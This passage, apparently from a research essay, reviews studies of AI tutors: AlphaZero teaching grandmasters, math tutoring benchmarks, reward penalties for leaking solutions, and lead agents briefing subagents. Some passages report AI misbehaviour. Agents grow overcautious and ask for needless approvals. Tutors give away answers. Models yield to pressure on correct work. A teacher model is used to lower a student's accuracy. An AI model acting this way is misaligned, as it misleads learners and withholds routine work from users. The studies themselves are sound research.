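| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept involved provoking a small weakness before carrying out a plan. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn would advance to attack it, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

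Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since any set of whole-number changes that fits these results gives at least 0.3. With an error of 0.3, the gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so chance variation between concepts is unlikely to explain all of it.

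The more serious problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. So some of the grandmasters' gain could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle or from an easier second set. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, but with four per concept, one set could easily be harder by chance. They did make the equivalent comparison for the machine student, by training it on random positions.

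Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think this is less likely in players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas. They call the study a proof of concept. It measures unaided performance, but they report no later test, so the players may have forgotten the ideas within a week.

The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the second round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

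#### A machine student as a screen for human lessons

Schut and colleagues used a network's ability to learn a concept as a sign that people could learn it too. If this works, it supports the view that teaching is partly one skill for any learner. It would also be useful to anyone who designs lessons. Grandmasters have little time to test lessons, but a developer could try thousands on networks and show people only the best.

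The study doesn't establish that the screen works, because the grandmasters never saw the concepts it rejected and might have learned them equally well. All 13 concepts they saw had passed, yet 5 brought no improvement, so a lesson that suits the network can still fail with a person. The preprint warns that teaching another AI agent may be inherently different from teaching humans.

The two kinds of student had little in common. The network was an earlier version of its teacher, with the same design and no habits from human chess, and it trained on its puzzles 50 times, its parameters changing gradually. The grandmasters saw a few solutions per concept and had to work out what linked them. They also had to overcome principles they had followed for decades, such as keeping the king safe and not giving up valuable pieces.

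In one of the failures, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space at the cost of a pawn, but missed it in a similar puzzle after the lesson. AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the side of the board instead of trying to win back lost material. The grandmaster had considered this move but rejected it because Black could defend the extra material with a rook. AlphaZero rated the rook as badly placed there. A machine student could reveal this kind of difficulty to a teacher only if it had learned to value material as people do, and building such a student would require studying how people play.

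## Whether teaching ability is separate from general ability

AlphaZero's mixed success with the grandmasters suggests that a program can play well without teaching equally well, at least if it cannot speak. In language models the two abilities may be inseparable, because the training that makes a model better at mathematics may also make it better at explaining mathematics. If so, nobody can build better AI tutors without also building better agents.

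Three views of the relationship are possible:

- the capability view: teaching comes with general ability, so the best general model is also the best tutor;
- the separate-skill view: teaching is an ability of its own, and skill at solving problems says little about it;
- the shared-core view: subject knowledge and diagnosis come with general ability, but a tutor also needs a habit of restraint, which developers have to train separately because they normally train models to answer.

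The capability view predicts that models better at solving problems will also be better at teaching, while the separate-skill view predicts little or no relation between the two. If the shared-core view is right, training a model to hold back answers should change how it tutors but have little effect on what it knows or how well it diagnoses a student's mistakes.

### Solving, diagnosis and teaching on one test

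Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, divide a mathematics tutor's abilities into three groups and test each one:

- expertise, which covers solving school word problems and turning a solution into questions for a student;
- student understanding, which covers judging whether a student's solution is right, finding its first wrong step, and reaching the right answer when the conversation contains a wrong one;
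- pedagogy, which covers writing the next reply to a student who has made a mistake.

To grade the replies, Macina and colleagues trained a small model to prefer questions and hints over replies that give away parts of the solution. Shown 482 pairs of replies by expert and novice teachers, it preferred the expert's 84% of the time. A tutor's score is the share of its replies that this grader prefers to what a human teacher wrote. Six of the eight models they tested scored as follows:

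| Model | Problems solved | First wrong step found | Replies preferred to the teacher's | Same, with detailed teaching instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 60% | 41% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 91% | 56% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 37% | 50% | 82% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro, Google's tutoring model | 94% | 57% | 64% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math (7 billion) | 88% | 47% | 6% | 7% |
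| SocraticLM, a tutor made from Qwen2.5-Math | 73% | 39% | 39% | 39% |

Macina and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between solving problems and teaching. The last two rows are the best evidence for this, because they compare the same model before and after it was retrained as a tutor. After retraining, the share of preferred replies rose by 33 points and the share of problems solved fell by 15. The retrained model, SocraticLM, was also much worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Its score fell from 0.43 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

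The other rows do not look like a trade-off. LearnLM is the best solver and ties for the best replies. The large Llama model solves far more problems than the small one and writes replies of almost the same quality. Across all eight models, the correlation between solving and reply quality works out at about −0.06, or practically none. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but the two abilities seem to vary independently, and the loss in SocraticLM may have more to do with its training.

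GPT-4o's scores favour the shared-core view. The grader preferred half of its replies when the prompt simply asked the model to respond as an experienced and caring teacher, and 82% when the prompt listed good teaching behaviours, such as nudging students and asking guiding questions. The model evidently had the ability already but did not use it by default.

Most models did worse in longer conversations. The large Llama model's score fell from 63% to 49%, while LearnLM's stayed at 66%. Tutoring well over many exchanges may therefore require more than general ability. But the grader scores style, rewarding a reply that asks a question without revealing any of the answer, whether or not a student would learn from it.

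### Training a solver to hold back

Several of the same researchers then tried to turn a solver into a tutor by reinforcement learning. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, started from an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and had it tutor a Llama model of similar size. The 10,000 training problems were ones that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time. After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times, and other models judged whether the tutor had been helpful without giving the solution away. The tutor's reward was

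r = s + λ(g − 1)

Here s is the share of the student's final answers that are correct, and g is 1 if every judge approves of the conversation and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the penalty for bad teaching.

Suppose a tutor gives away the answer and the student then succeeds 100% of the time. The judges reject the conversation, so the reward is 1 − λ. With λ = 0, the tutor gets the full reward of 1. With λ = 0.5, it gets 0.5, which is still more than it would get for honest guidance that leaves the student succeeding less than half the time. With λ = 1 or more, the reward is zero or negative, so giving away the answer can never beat a conversation that the judges accept.

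On 500 new problems, the results were:

| Tutor | Gain in student's solve rate | Conversations with solution leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
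| 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, no tutor training | 38.7 points | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o, no tutor training | 33.1 points | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 prevented most leaks, cutting leakage by 64 percentage points while lowering student success by only 5 points. LearnLM hardly ever leaked, but it hardly helped students either. The same happened when Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded only the judges' approval. Leakage fell to 3.4%, and the student gained just 7.6 points.

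The researchers report that their training preserved the model's own problem-solving. One version's score fell from 86.8% to 86.1% on the school problems of GSM8K and from 75.4% to 73.6% on a set of competition problems. The results on MathTutorBench are less favourable, where the model solved 87% of problems before training, 79% after training with λ = 0.75 and 83% with λ = 1.25. It solved 86% with λ = 0, so the loss seems to come from the penalty. Perhaps a model that has learned to withhold answers sometimes also withholds them when its own problem-solving is tested.

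Even so, the drop in solving ability is much smaller than with imitation. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to copy conversations that the judges had accepted, its GSM8K score fell to 79.5% and its competition score to 66.0%. Much of the apparent conflict between solving and teaching therefore depends on the training method.

Training changed how the model replied without making it better at finding students' mistakes, as the shared-core view predicts. The original model found a student's first wrong step 39% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained with λ = 0.75 and 35% for the version trained with λ = 1.25. The MathTutorBench grader preferred the original model's replies to a teacher's 37% of the time, and this rose to 48% and 57% for the two trained versions.

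The "gain in solve rate" does not measure learning, because the simulated student can still see the whole conversation when it answers, and a leaked answer counts as a success. The gain is closer to practice performance than to unaided performance. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one simulated student, and that a real test of learning would come later and use different problems.

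### Whether better solvers teach better

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* gives the capability view some support. In that 2025 study, expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models replied to the same student mistakes. Larger models generally received higher ratings for teaching quality than smaller ones and came close to the experts on average. Ratings tended to be higher for replies that pressed students to be accurate and explain their reasoning, and lower for very polite replies.

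Those ratings concern single replies, whereas *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the student improved. Each of thirteen open models taught all thirteen, including itself, on olympiad mathematics, competitive programming, puzzles about unfamiliar languages and puzzles with coloured grids. The student had up to ten attempts at each problem. The teacher wrote feedback on each wrong attempt and was instructed not to reveal the answer.

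Students improve with more attempts even if nobody teaches them, so Cupiał and colleagues also had them retry without feedback. In mathematics, this brought the students to an average of 43.9%. They reached 48.6% with feedback they wrote for themselves and 60.5% with feedback from the best teacher for each student, about 17 points more than with retrying alone.

Improvement depended far more on the student model than on the teacher model. Differences between students accounted for 80 to 96% of the variation, depending on the kind of task, and differences between teachers for 1 to 13%. Still, a student's final accuracy was on average 9 to 16 points higher with its best teacher than with its worst.

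Cupiał and colleagues found that better solvers were only somewhat better teachers. The correlation between the solving and teaching rankings was 0.21 in mathematics and 0.53 in programming, with the other two tasks in between; identical rankings would give a correlation of 1. When they compared two teachers of the same student, the weaker solver was the better teacher 30 to 41% of the time.

A Gemma model from Google with 26 billion parameters was the best mathematics teacher for ten of the thirteen students, although it solved only about 24% of the problems on its first attempt. OpenAI's GPT-OSS model, with 120 billion parameters, solved about 55%. The Gemma model reached 50% after ten attempts without feedback, so its first-attempt score may understate its ability, but GPT-OSS reached 68% under the same conditions. Cupiał and colleagues suggest that a teacher must also identify the student's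 particular error and explain it in a way the student can use.

This counts against the simple capability view, as does the earlier result in which a ten-step program taught better than frontier models. But it doesn't show that teaching people is a separate skill, because the students were all models and holding back help hardly mattered. In one of the grid puzzles, the teacher told the student how to turn each of the four copies of a shape, so the student only had to draw them. That is excellent feedback for a program that has to finish a task, but a tutor who did the same for a child would be giving away the answer.

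### Lessons without the exam questions

A teacher that sees the student's problem can leak part of the solution, so *TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher only a list of the topics behind each question in China's university entrance exam. The teacher explains the topics in a conversation of up to 30 turns, and the student then answers the question. The student, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 60.5% on the 166 mathematics questions before the lessons.

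The best teacher, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, raised the student's score by 7.63 points. Much of that gain did not depend on who taught. Showing the student the list of topics without a lesson raised its score by 4.37 points, and lessons from another copy of the student's own model raised it by 6.01. Lessons from GPT-5 raised it by 7.10. The gains from all the teachers fell between 6.01 and 7.63 points, a difference equivalent to fewer than three exam questions.

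Li and colleagues call teaching a dimension separate from problem-solving. Their results are weak evidence for this, because the paper doesn't compare the gains each teacher produced with that teacher's own exam score, and the gains barely differ between teachers. The results don't favour the capability view either, since GPT-5 taught this student only about a point better than the student's own model did. The student may have been the limit. Before any lesson, it had already answered 97.6% of the questions correctly at least once when given 64 tries at each. The lessons mostly made it more reliable at things it could already do, which is different from teaching someone who doesn't know how to borrow in subtraction.

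Lessons also failed to help in several subjects. GPT-5 raised the student's score by 4.9 points in history, but in chemistry the score fell from 72.2% to 66.5%. Most of the drop in chemistry may come from the list of topics, because the list alone lowered the score to 67.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that topics help when a question applies them directly, and help less when the student has to interpret a complicated situation first.

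They then gave the teachers example problems to use. This is standard practice with people, but here it reduced GPT-5's gain in mathematics from 7.1 to 4.1 points, and that of Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus from 7.1 to 2.7. The models could solve the examples, but in the conversations that Li and colleagues read, they had started correcting the student's mistakes in them and neglected the underlying ideas.

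### Size is a poor guide to restraint

*CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) tested eleven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters as tutors for children aged roughly 11 to 14, who program a virtual robot by dragging blocks together. In a typical question, a child's robot keeps stopping because the program lacks a loop. A good tutor would direct the child's attention to when the robot checks its sensor rather than say which block to add.

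Lane and Kageler graded replies on eight criteria. The one closest to restraint asks whether the tutor gives a hint rather than the solution. Scores on it ranged from 6% to 81%, with little relation to size:

| Model | Parameters | Hint rather than solution | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 81% | 89% |
| Nemotron | 120 billion | 81% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 (small) | 4 billion | 75% | 72% |
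| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 69% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | 44% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 6% | 64% |

Qwen3-Coder specialises in writing programs but was one of the worst programming tutors. It tended to produce long replies formatted for professional developers. GPT-OSS usually gave the child a clear next step, but it completed that step itself. Lane and Kageler call this a "helpfulness compulsion" and suspect it comes from training that rewards a model for solving a user's problem as directly as possible.

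The scores are rough. Only eight questions test the hint criterion, so 6% is one point out of sixteen and 81% is thirteen. Lane and Kageler wrote all the questions, and no child saw the replies. But the difference between one point and thirteen is probably real, and hard to explain by general ability.

Restraint also includes not interrupting a student who is doing well. *DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) describes a student who correctly worked out that a printing job costs $270 including tax. The tutor, SocraticLM, replied that the student seemed to have left out the tax. The student changed the answer to $250 and needed several more exchanges to convince the tutor that the first answer had been right.

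Pal and colleagues measure the value of stepping in by comparing it with letting the student carry on:

value of an action = expected progress after the action − expected progress without it

Pal and colleagues estimate a hint's value by having a simulated student continue several times with the hint and several times without it. Another model scores each continuation 1 for clear progress, 0.5 for partial progress or 0 for none. If the average is 0.6 both with and without the hint, the hint is worth nothing. Nearly half of the interventions in the tutoring data they examined were worth nothing or did harm. Pal and colleagues think this is because whoever writes such data already knows the answer, so stepping in always looks justified.

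Pal and colleagues' own tutor first decides whether to step in and what kind of help to give, and only then writes the reply. It almost stopped intervening unnecessarily. Simulated students reached the right solution in three or four fewer turns than with other tutors that teach by asking questions, although finishing sooner does not mean that a student has learned more. Pal and colleagues could therefore improve the decision separately from the wording, which fits the shared-core view.

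### Scores that don't measure learning

These tests used simulated students or graded the tutor's replies, as is common in the field. None measured what a person could do later without the AI. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of AI tutoring. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 34 reported any later result for a learner or a task. Only nine studies had a tutor that estimated what the student knew and used an explicit teaching policy to act on that estimate, and also measured an outcome.

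An older comparison shows that style ratings can mislead. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) gave three models 75 situations from real algebra practice. An automatic grader approved 68% of the smallest model's responses to errors, against 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for the largest Llama model, with wide margins of error. Yet the smallest model produced some garbled text, and only about a third of its responses contained the three suggestions the researchers had requested.

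Borchers and Shou then deleted the student's wrong steps from the prompt to see whether the advice changed. Only the large Llama model's advice changed by more than chance would explain. The model with the highest rating gave much the same advice whether or not the prompt included the wrong steps. A grader that rewards gentle, open questions can therefore give a high rating to a model that doesn't diagnose the student's mistakes at all.

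This matters for the shared-core view too, because much of the evidence for it comes from models judging how well other models hold back answers. That evidence shows that developers can change how much a tutor gives away, but finding out how much people gain from the change requires trials with pupils.

### Whether the trade-off persists in frontier models

The models that Macina and colleagues tested in early 2025 are now old. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, October 2026) tested thirteen newer ones on 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up roofs and bridges. Each model first solved the problems, then looked at worked solutions from imaginary students.

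The best models solved almost everything. When the researchers planted a single error in a solution, all thirteen models found it and named the right step in 90 to 100% of cases, although its position was often easy to guess. The models differed much more when a student with a correct solution insisted that it was wrong. The student says that friends, the professor and the textbook all have a different answer, and demands to know where the mistake is.

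| Model | Problems solved | Correct work confirmed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Some of these failures occur because a model can't solve the problem itself, so Apostolakis and colleagues also counted failures on only the problems that each model had already solved. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct work on 1.6% of these problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash on 50.0%. The researchers did not show the models the same correct work with a neutral question, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault rather than a tendency to agree with the student.

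GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are excellent at both solving problems and this part of tutoring, so a model doesn't have to trade one for the other. But GPT-5.6 Sol gave in to the student far more often than Gemini 4 Argon, even though it solved slightly more problems. From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, solving improved by 3 points and firmness under pressure by 28. The results don't show whether Google trained the newer model specifically to be firm or whether its firmness came from some broader improvement.

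Firmness also differs from withholding answers. Apostolakis and colleagues did not instruct the models to tutor or grade their explanations, so a model could score 100% and still give every student a full solution. *FairTutor* (2026) offers a little evidence that very capable models can be good tutors by most standards without being fully reliable at withholding answers. This tutoring system saves money by using an expensive model for only some questions, and it checks and revises replies. The expensive model averaged 4.874 out of 5 for tutoring quality but still gave away some answers.

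### Whether instructions are enough

If a prompt could make any capable model hold back, restraint would need no separate training, and the shared-core view would come close to the capability view. Prompts often help a lot. Detailed instructions raised GPT-4o from 50% to 82% on MathTutorBench. Lane and Kageler tested a longer prompt, with instructions to praise what works before addressing errors and to guide rather than fix. It raised the overall scores of ten of their eleven models by an average of 11 points. They wrote the prompt after seeing the models fail on the same 17 questions, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

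Prompts do little to improve teaching in some other models. GPT-OSS scored 6% for hints with the improved prompt, even though the prompt included an instruction to withhold answers. On MathTutorBench, the detailed instructions raised Qwen2.5-Math's score only from 6% to 7%. A model's ability to follow teaching instructions seems to depend on its earlier training, and specialised training in mathematics or programming may weaken that ability.

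Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, reports that prompting alone does not make a capable model reliably withhold answers when a frustrated student presses it. Pisan's programming tutor uses other parts of the system to control how much help the model gives. Before each reply, ordinary software reads the student's record and sets a limit on an eight-step scale of help. A filter removes any solution code, and a second language model checks risky replies against the limit. The tutor met all four of Pisan's standards in tests with scripted rather than real students.

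A fixed ban on giving answers would not be enough, however. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) contrasts the information a tutor withholds with ordinary harmful content, which a filter can always block. According to the paper, what a tutor may reveal depends on the problem and the student's state, and can change within one conversation. A child who has tried borrowing in subtraction three times may need to see it done. A tutor therefore has to judge what the student understands to know when to withhold an answer. If its model of the learner is poor, it will hold back at the wrong times, however well its developers have trained it to hold back.

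### What developers could improve alone

The shared-core view fits this evidence best. Subject knowledge and much of diagnosis appear to improve as models become more capable, and developers cannot reserve those improvements for pupils. Restraint, however, varies widely among models of similar ability. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues changed it with one round of training that barely affected diagnosis and slightly lowered the tutor's own problem-solving scores. Differential development calls for improvements that make a model a better tutor without making it better at solving problems.

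This success is narrower than the no-use claim needs, because some forms of restraint are useful outside teaching. Like a tutor, an agent will do its job badly if it abandons correct work because a user insists it is wrong. Pisan proposes the method of limits and checks for any agent that must refuse to use an ability it has, and the last model-training experiments with hidden solutions showed that withholding can also make a better student model. The habit that looks most specific to human tutoring is giving less help than one could to someone who asks for more, because that person will later have to manage alone.

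## Agents that teach other agents while they work

The software normally discards a subagent once it has returned its result, so the subagent seldom has to manage alone later. The agent in charge, or lead agent, may therefore only need to brief its subagents rather than teach them.

A brief helps an agent with one task, while teaching helps it do later tasks unaided. Suppose a lead agent is repairing the software of an online shop and sends a subagent to find the code that handles refunds. The brief states what to look for, where to start and what to send back. If the lead also explains how the software is organised, and the subagent later finds the shipping code without a brief, the lead has taught it something. Writing a brief can involve parts of teaching, such as working out what the reader doesn't know, but not the parts that help learning last.

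### One model explaining to another

Saha, Hase and Bansal tested both kinds of help in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023). One language model taught another only by writing explanations, without changing the student's weights. The models are old and were small even in 2023, but the experiments separate four questions that developers tend to treat as one when they describe agents.

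#### Whether an explanation helps

Most of the tests used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require background facts. One question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. A helpful explanation includes the facts that Caesar had three children and Khan sixteen, but not the answer. Normally the student writes its own explanation and then answers. When the teacher intervenes, the student reads the teacher's explanation instead.

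| Student | Teacher | Correct with own explanations | Correct with teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL, a larger model | 58.5% | 63.0% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 65 billion | 61.1% | 69.4% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | People | 61.1% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | LLaMA, 7 billion | 77.6% | 69.1% |

Stronger models helped weaker ones, and weaker models made stronger ones worse. The human explanations helped most. People wrote them for the dataset, with no particular student in mind, so their advantage probably comes from accurate facts rather than skill at tutoring.

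#### When to intervene

Explaining takes time, so Saha and colleagues gave the teacher a budget, the share of questions it could explain. To spend the budget well, the teacher ranks the questions with an intervention function. It first sees a few examples of how the student answers with and without help. For each new question it then estimates the probability that the student will give the correct answer alone (c_pre) and after reading the explanation (c_post). The expected utility of explaining is

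U = c_post − c_pre

Suppose there are five questions and the teacher can explain only one.

| Question | c_pre | c_post | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Without help, the student can expect 2.5 correct answers. A teacher who picks the question the student finds hardest explains B and raises the expected total to 2.6. A teacher who picks the question the student is most likely to get right after an explanation chooses A, which the student would probably have got right anyway, so the total rises only to 2.55. A teacher using the intervention function explains C and raises the total to 2.9. Even a teacher who can explain all five questions should skip D, because its explanation would confuse the student. Explaining the other four gives an expected 3.3 correct answers,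 while explaining all five gives 3.1. Pal and colleagues' later measure of a hint's value to a pupil has the same form.

In the experiment, Flan-T5-XL taught a smaller model. When the teacher could explain only 20% of the questions, choosing them by expected utility raised the student's accuracy by up to 7 points. Accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions and fell to 63% when it explained them all. Ranking the questions by the teacher's confidence did not work, because that confidence contains no information about the student.

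These figures overstate the teacher's ability, because it had the correct answers when it calculated the utility. On a yes-or-no question, a teacher with the answer key can tell which of its explanations would mislead the student. That is probably how the student reached 71% when the larger model scores only 68% alone. When the teacher used its own answers instead, the gain at the 20% budget shrank to at most 2 points, though the result was still within a point of that from explaining every question. When the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA taught the smallest LLaMA without the key, the gain was up to 5 points and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02).

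Better diagnosis would have helped much more. When the teacher used the student's real probabilities instead of estimating them, accuracy reached 76% on the 20% budget. Both this result and the 7-point gain depend on the answer key, so the difference between them comes from the teacher's inaccurate estimates of the student.

#### Whether to fit the explanation to the student

Saha and colleagues then gave the teacher examples of human explanations that had turned this student's wrong answers into right ones, and had it write in the same way. This added about 2 points at the 20% budget. With the LLaMA models it added 2.4 points, which could be chance (p = 0.09). The evidence is therefore stronger for choosing which questions to explain than for tailoring the explanations, at least for models of that generation.

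#### Whether the gains carry over

In the first three experiments the teacher only briefed the student, with each explanation helping on the question it came with. In the fourth, the teacher explained two questions in each of five rounds. These explained questions stayed in the student's prompt while it answered new questions without help. The student's accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%. Similar examples with answers but no explanations raised it to 59%, and examples the student had explained to itself lowered it.

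This is teaching by the definition above, but the student still had the lesson in its prompt during the test. If the researchers had cleared the prompt, the student would have lost the whole gain. The final score is also close to the 61.1% that the same model reached in the first experiment with a few human-written examples in its prompt, so the lesson did little more than replace those examples.

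The intervention function can also be used to make a student perform worse. A teacher that explained the questions with the lowest expected utility reduced its student's accuracy to chance after intervening on 60% of the questions.

### When the student asks

A teacher has less to diagnose if the student can say what it needs. In *Socratic Students*, Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a small student model question a stronger teacher model about a problem the student could not solve. The student could ask five questions, and the teacher had instructions not to reveal the answer. After each reply, the student made five attempts at the problem, and its score was the chance that at least one was right.

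A Qwen student with 7 billion parameters rose from 10% to 96% on school mathematics and gained 47 points on programming. Ambati and colleagues then trained it to ask better questions. At each turn they sampled several candidate questions, put them all to the teacher, and rewarded the one that led to the most correct answers. After a single reply, the trained student scored 71% on mathematics, compared with 51% for an untrained student given the same initial feedback on its work.

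Ambati and colleagues also varied the size of the teacher from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Size hardly mattered in mathematics, where a copy of the student did about as well as the largest teacher. They conclude that the benefit comes more from reasoning in conversation than from the teacher's strength. The test probably exaggerates this benefit, because the student had to give only a final answer and could write out the steps only in the conversation. An ordinary Qwen model of the student's size solves most such problems when it can show its working.

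On code, the teachers with 32 and 72 billion parameters raised the score by about 30 and 40 points, while those with 7 and 14 billion lowered it. The 14-billion-parameter teacher lowered it even though the researchers gave it only problems it could solve itself. Ambati and colleagues suspect that it could not convey its reasoning and sent the student down unproductive paths. An early mistake does more harm in a program than in a short sum, where each step follows from the last. An agent that delegates programming may therefore be a good solver and a poor helper, like some of the models that Cupiał and colleagues tested. But this experiment measures briefing, because it scored the student on the same problem it had discussed, as did most of the experiments by Saha and colleagues.

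### How lead agents write their briefs

Developers of working systems also describe briefing. Anthropic's 2025 *How we built our multi agent research system* describes a lead agent that splits a research question among subagents, which search in parallel. On the company's own tests, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than the same model working alone. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the quality of the briefs, because a team also does more searching.

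Vague instructions about the semiconductor shortage led subagents to repeat one another's work or leave gaps, according to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*. In a post about Anthropic's account, the developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes other early failures, including agents that started 50 subagents for a simple query or distracted each other with constant updates. Anthropic responded with fuller task descriptions that give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear limits on what to cover. These descriptions aren't meant to make the subagent more capable afterwards, and they couldn't, because its whole conversation is thrown away. *Subagents 入門*, Jasper's (2026) notes on Anthropic's course for developers, explains that a subagent starts with little more than standing instructions and a task description,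 and that only a summary is returned before the conversation is discarded.

Anthropic said in 2025 that agents were not yet great at delegating in real time. By November 2026 it had put one lead agent in charge of 999 helpers. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how this team wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. The team took 28.7 hours, while an earlier team had needed 11 days and a researcher's direction. The new team had a head start, with 47 results already proved and a list of intermediate goals, and it ran on a newer model.

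Anthropic gave the team very little structure. It told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to check with the lead if a task was unclear. The instruction to the helpers leaves some of the diagnosis to the student, as in *Socratic Students*. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. In the earlier project, the first attempts had failed because agents lost track of what others had done, and a shared record of the proof's unfinished parts solved that. A defender of the no-use claim can cite this as a case where software worked around a limit that people would have handled by explaining patiently.

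Anthropic now also advises many customers to delegate less work to subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026) reports that a single agent with access to written instructions frequently did better work than a team of specialised subagents, often faster and at lower cost. These are the company's own comparisons, and it does not name the customers. Cornelißen's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) highlights one reason Anthropic gives, that every handoff between agents is a summary and loses some detail. Keeping the work with one agent avoids that loss, which better explanation would only reduce.

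Agents that work together for longer may have the most need for a picture of one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and a defined result, but have difficulty when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals. A good brief is enough for a tool, while a learner model could be useful for working with a peer for weeks. But conflicting goals may equally explain the difficulty. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), agents that served different users and shared a budget did better with a designated leader and clearly stated priorities, neither of which requires teaching.

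### Lessons that outlive the agent

If the subagent disappears, a lesson has to be kept somewhere else, so developers and agents write it into a file that later agents read. One kind of file holds standing notes, which an agent sees at the start of every job. Another kind, called a skill file, contains instructions for one type of work, and the agent opens it only when that work comes up.

In the online shop, the lead could write down how the software is organised, and next week a different agent could read the file and find the shipping code without being briefed. This helps with later tasks, as teaching does, but the agent that reads the file has not changed and would be lost again if someone deleted it. By the strict definition, the file is therefore a reusable brief rather than teaching. The distinction hardly matters to an agent's owner, because the file can remain available for every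 later job, which an employer can seldom count on with a person.

Whoever writes a stored lesson has to decide how much to include. If 1,000 agents each read a 500-word note, they read 500,000 words in total, compared with 10,000 if only the 20 that need it open it. suwa_nobu reports in *Claude Code のサブエージェントにも CLAUDE.md は全部渡る。外す設定ができた* that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, passes its standing notes to subagents in full, and that in September 2026 it gained a setting that leaves them out.

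The right amount of instruction also depends on the reader, which changes with every new model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) warns that harnesses, the supporting software agents run inside, contain assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these go out of date as models improve. Each such assumption is a crude learner model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* announced that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its more advanced models. Teachers face the same problem when pupils outgrow the fully worked solutions that once helped them.

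Stored lessons can also do harm as they accumulate. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* recommends that developers review skill files and instructions written for earlier models. It also describes agents that grow so cautious that they ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back from routine work, and recommends deleting some of the notes and rules that agents carry. An agent that could judge which of its old notes the next reader still needs could do this pruning itself, but in most published examples so far, people do it.

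### The parts of teaching that agents can use

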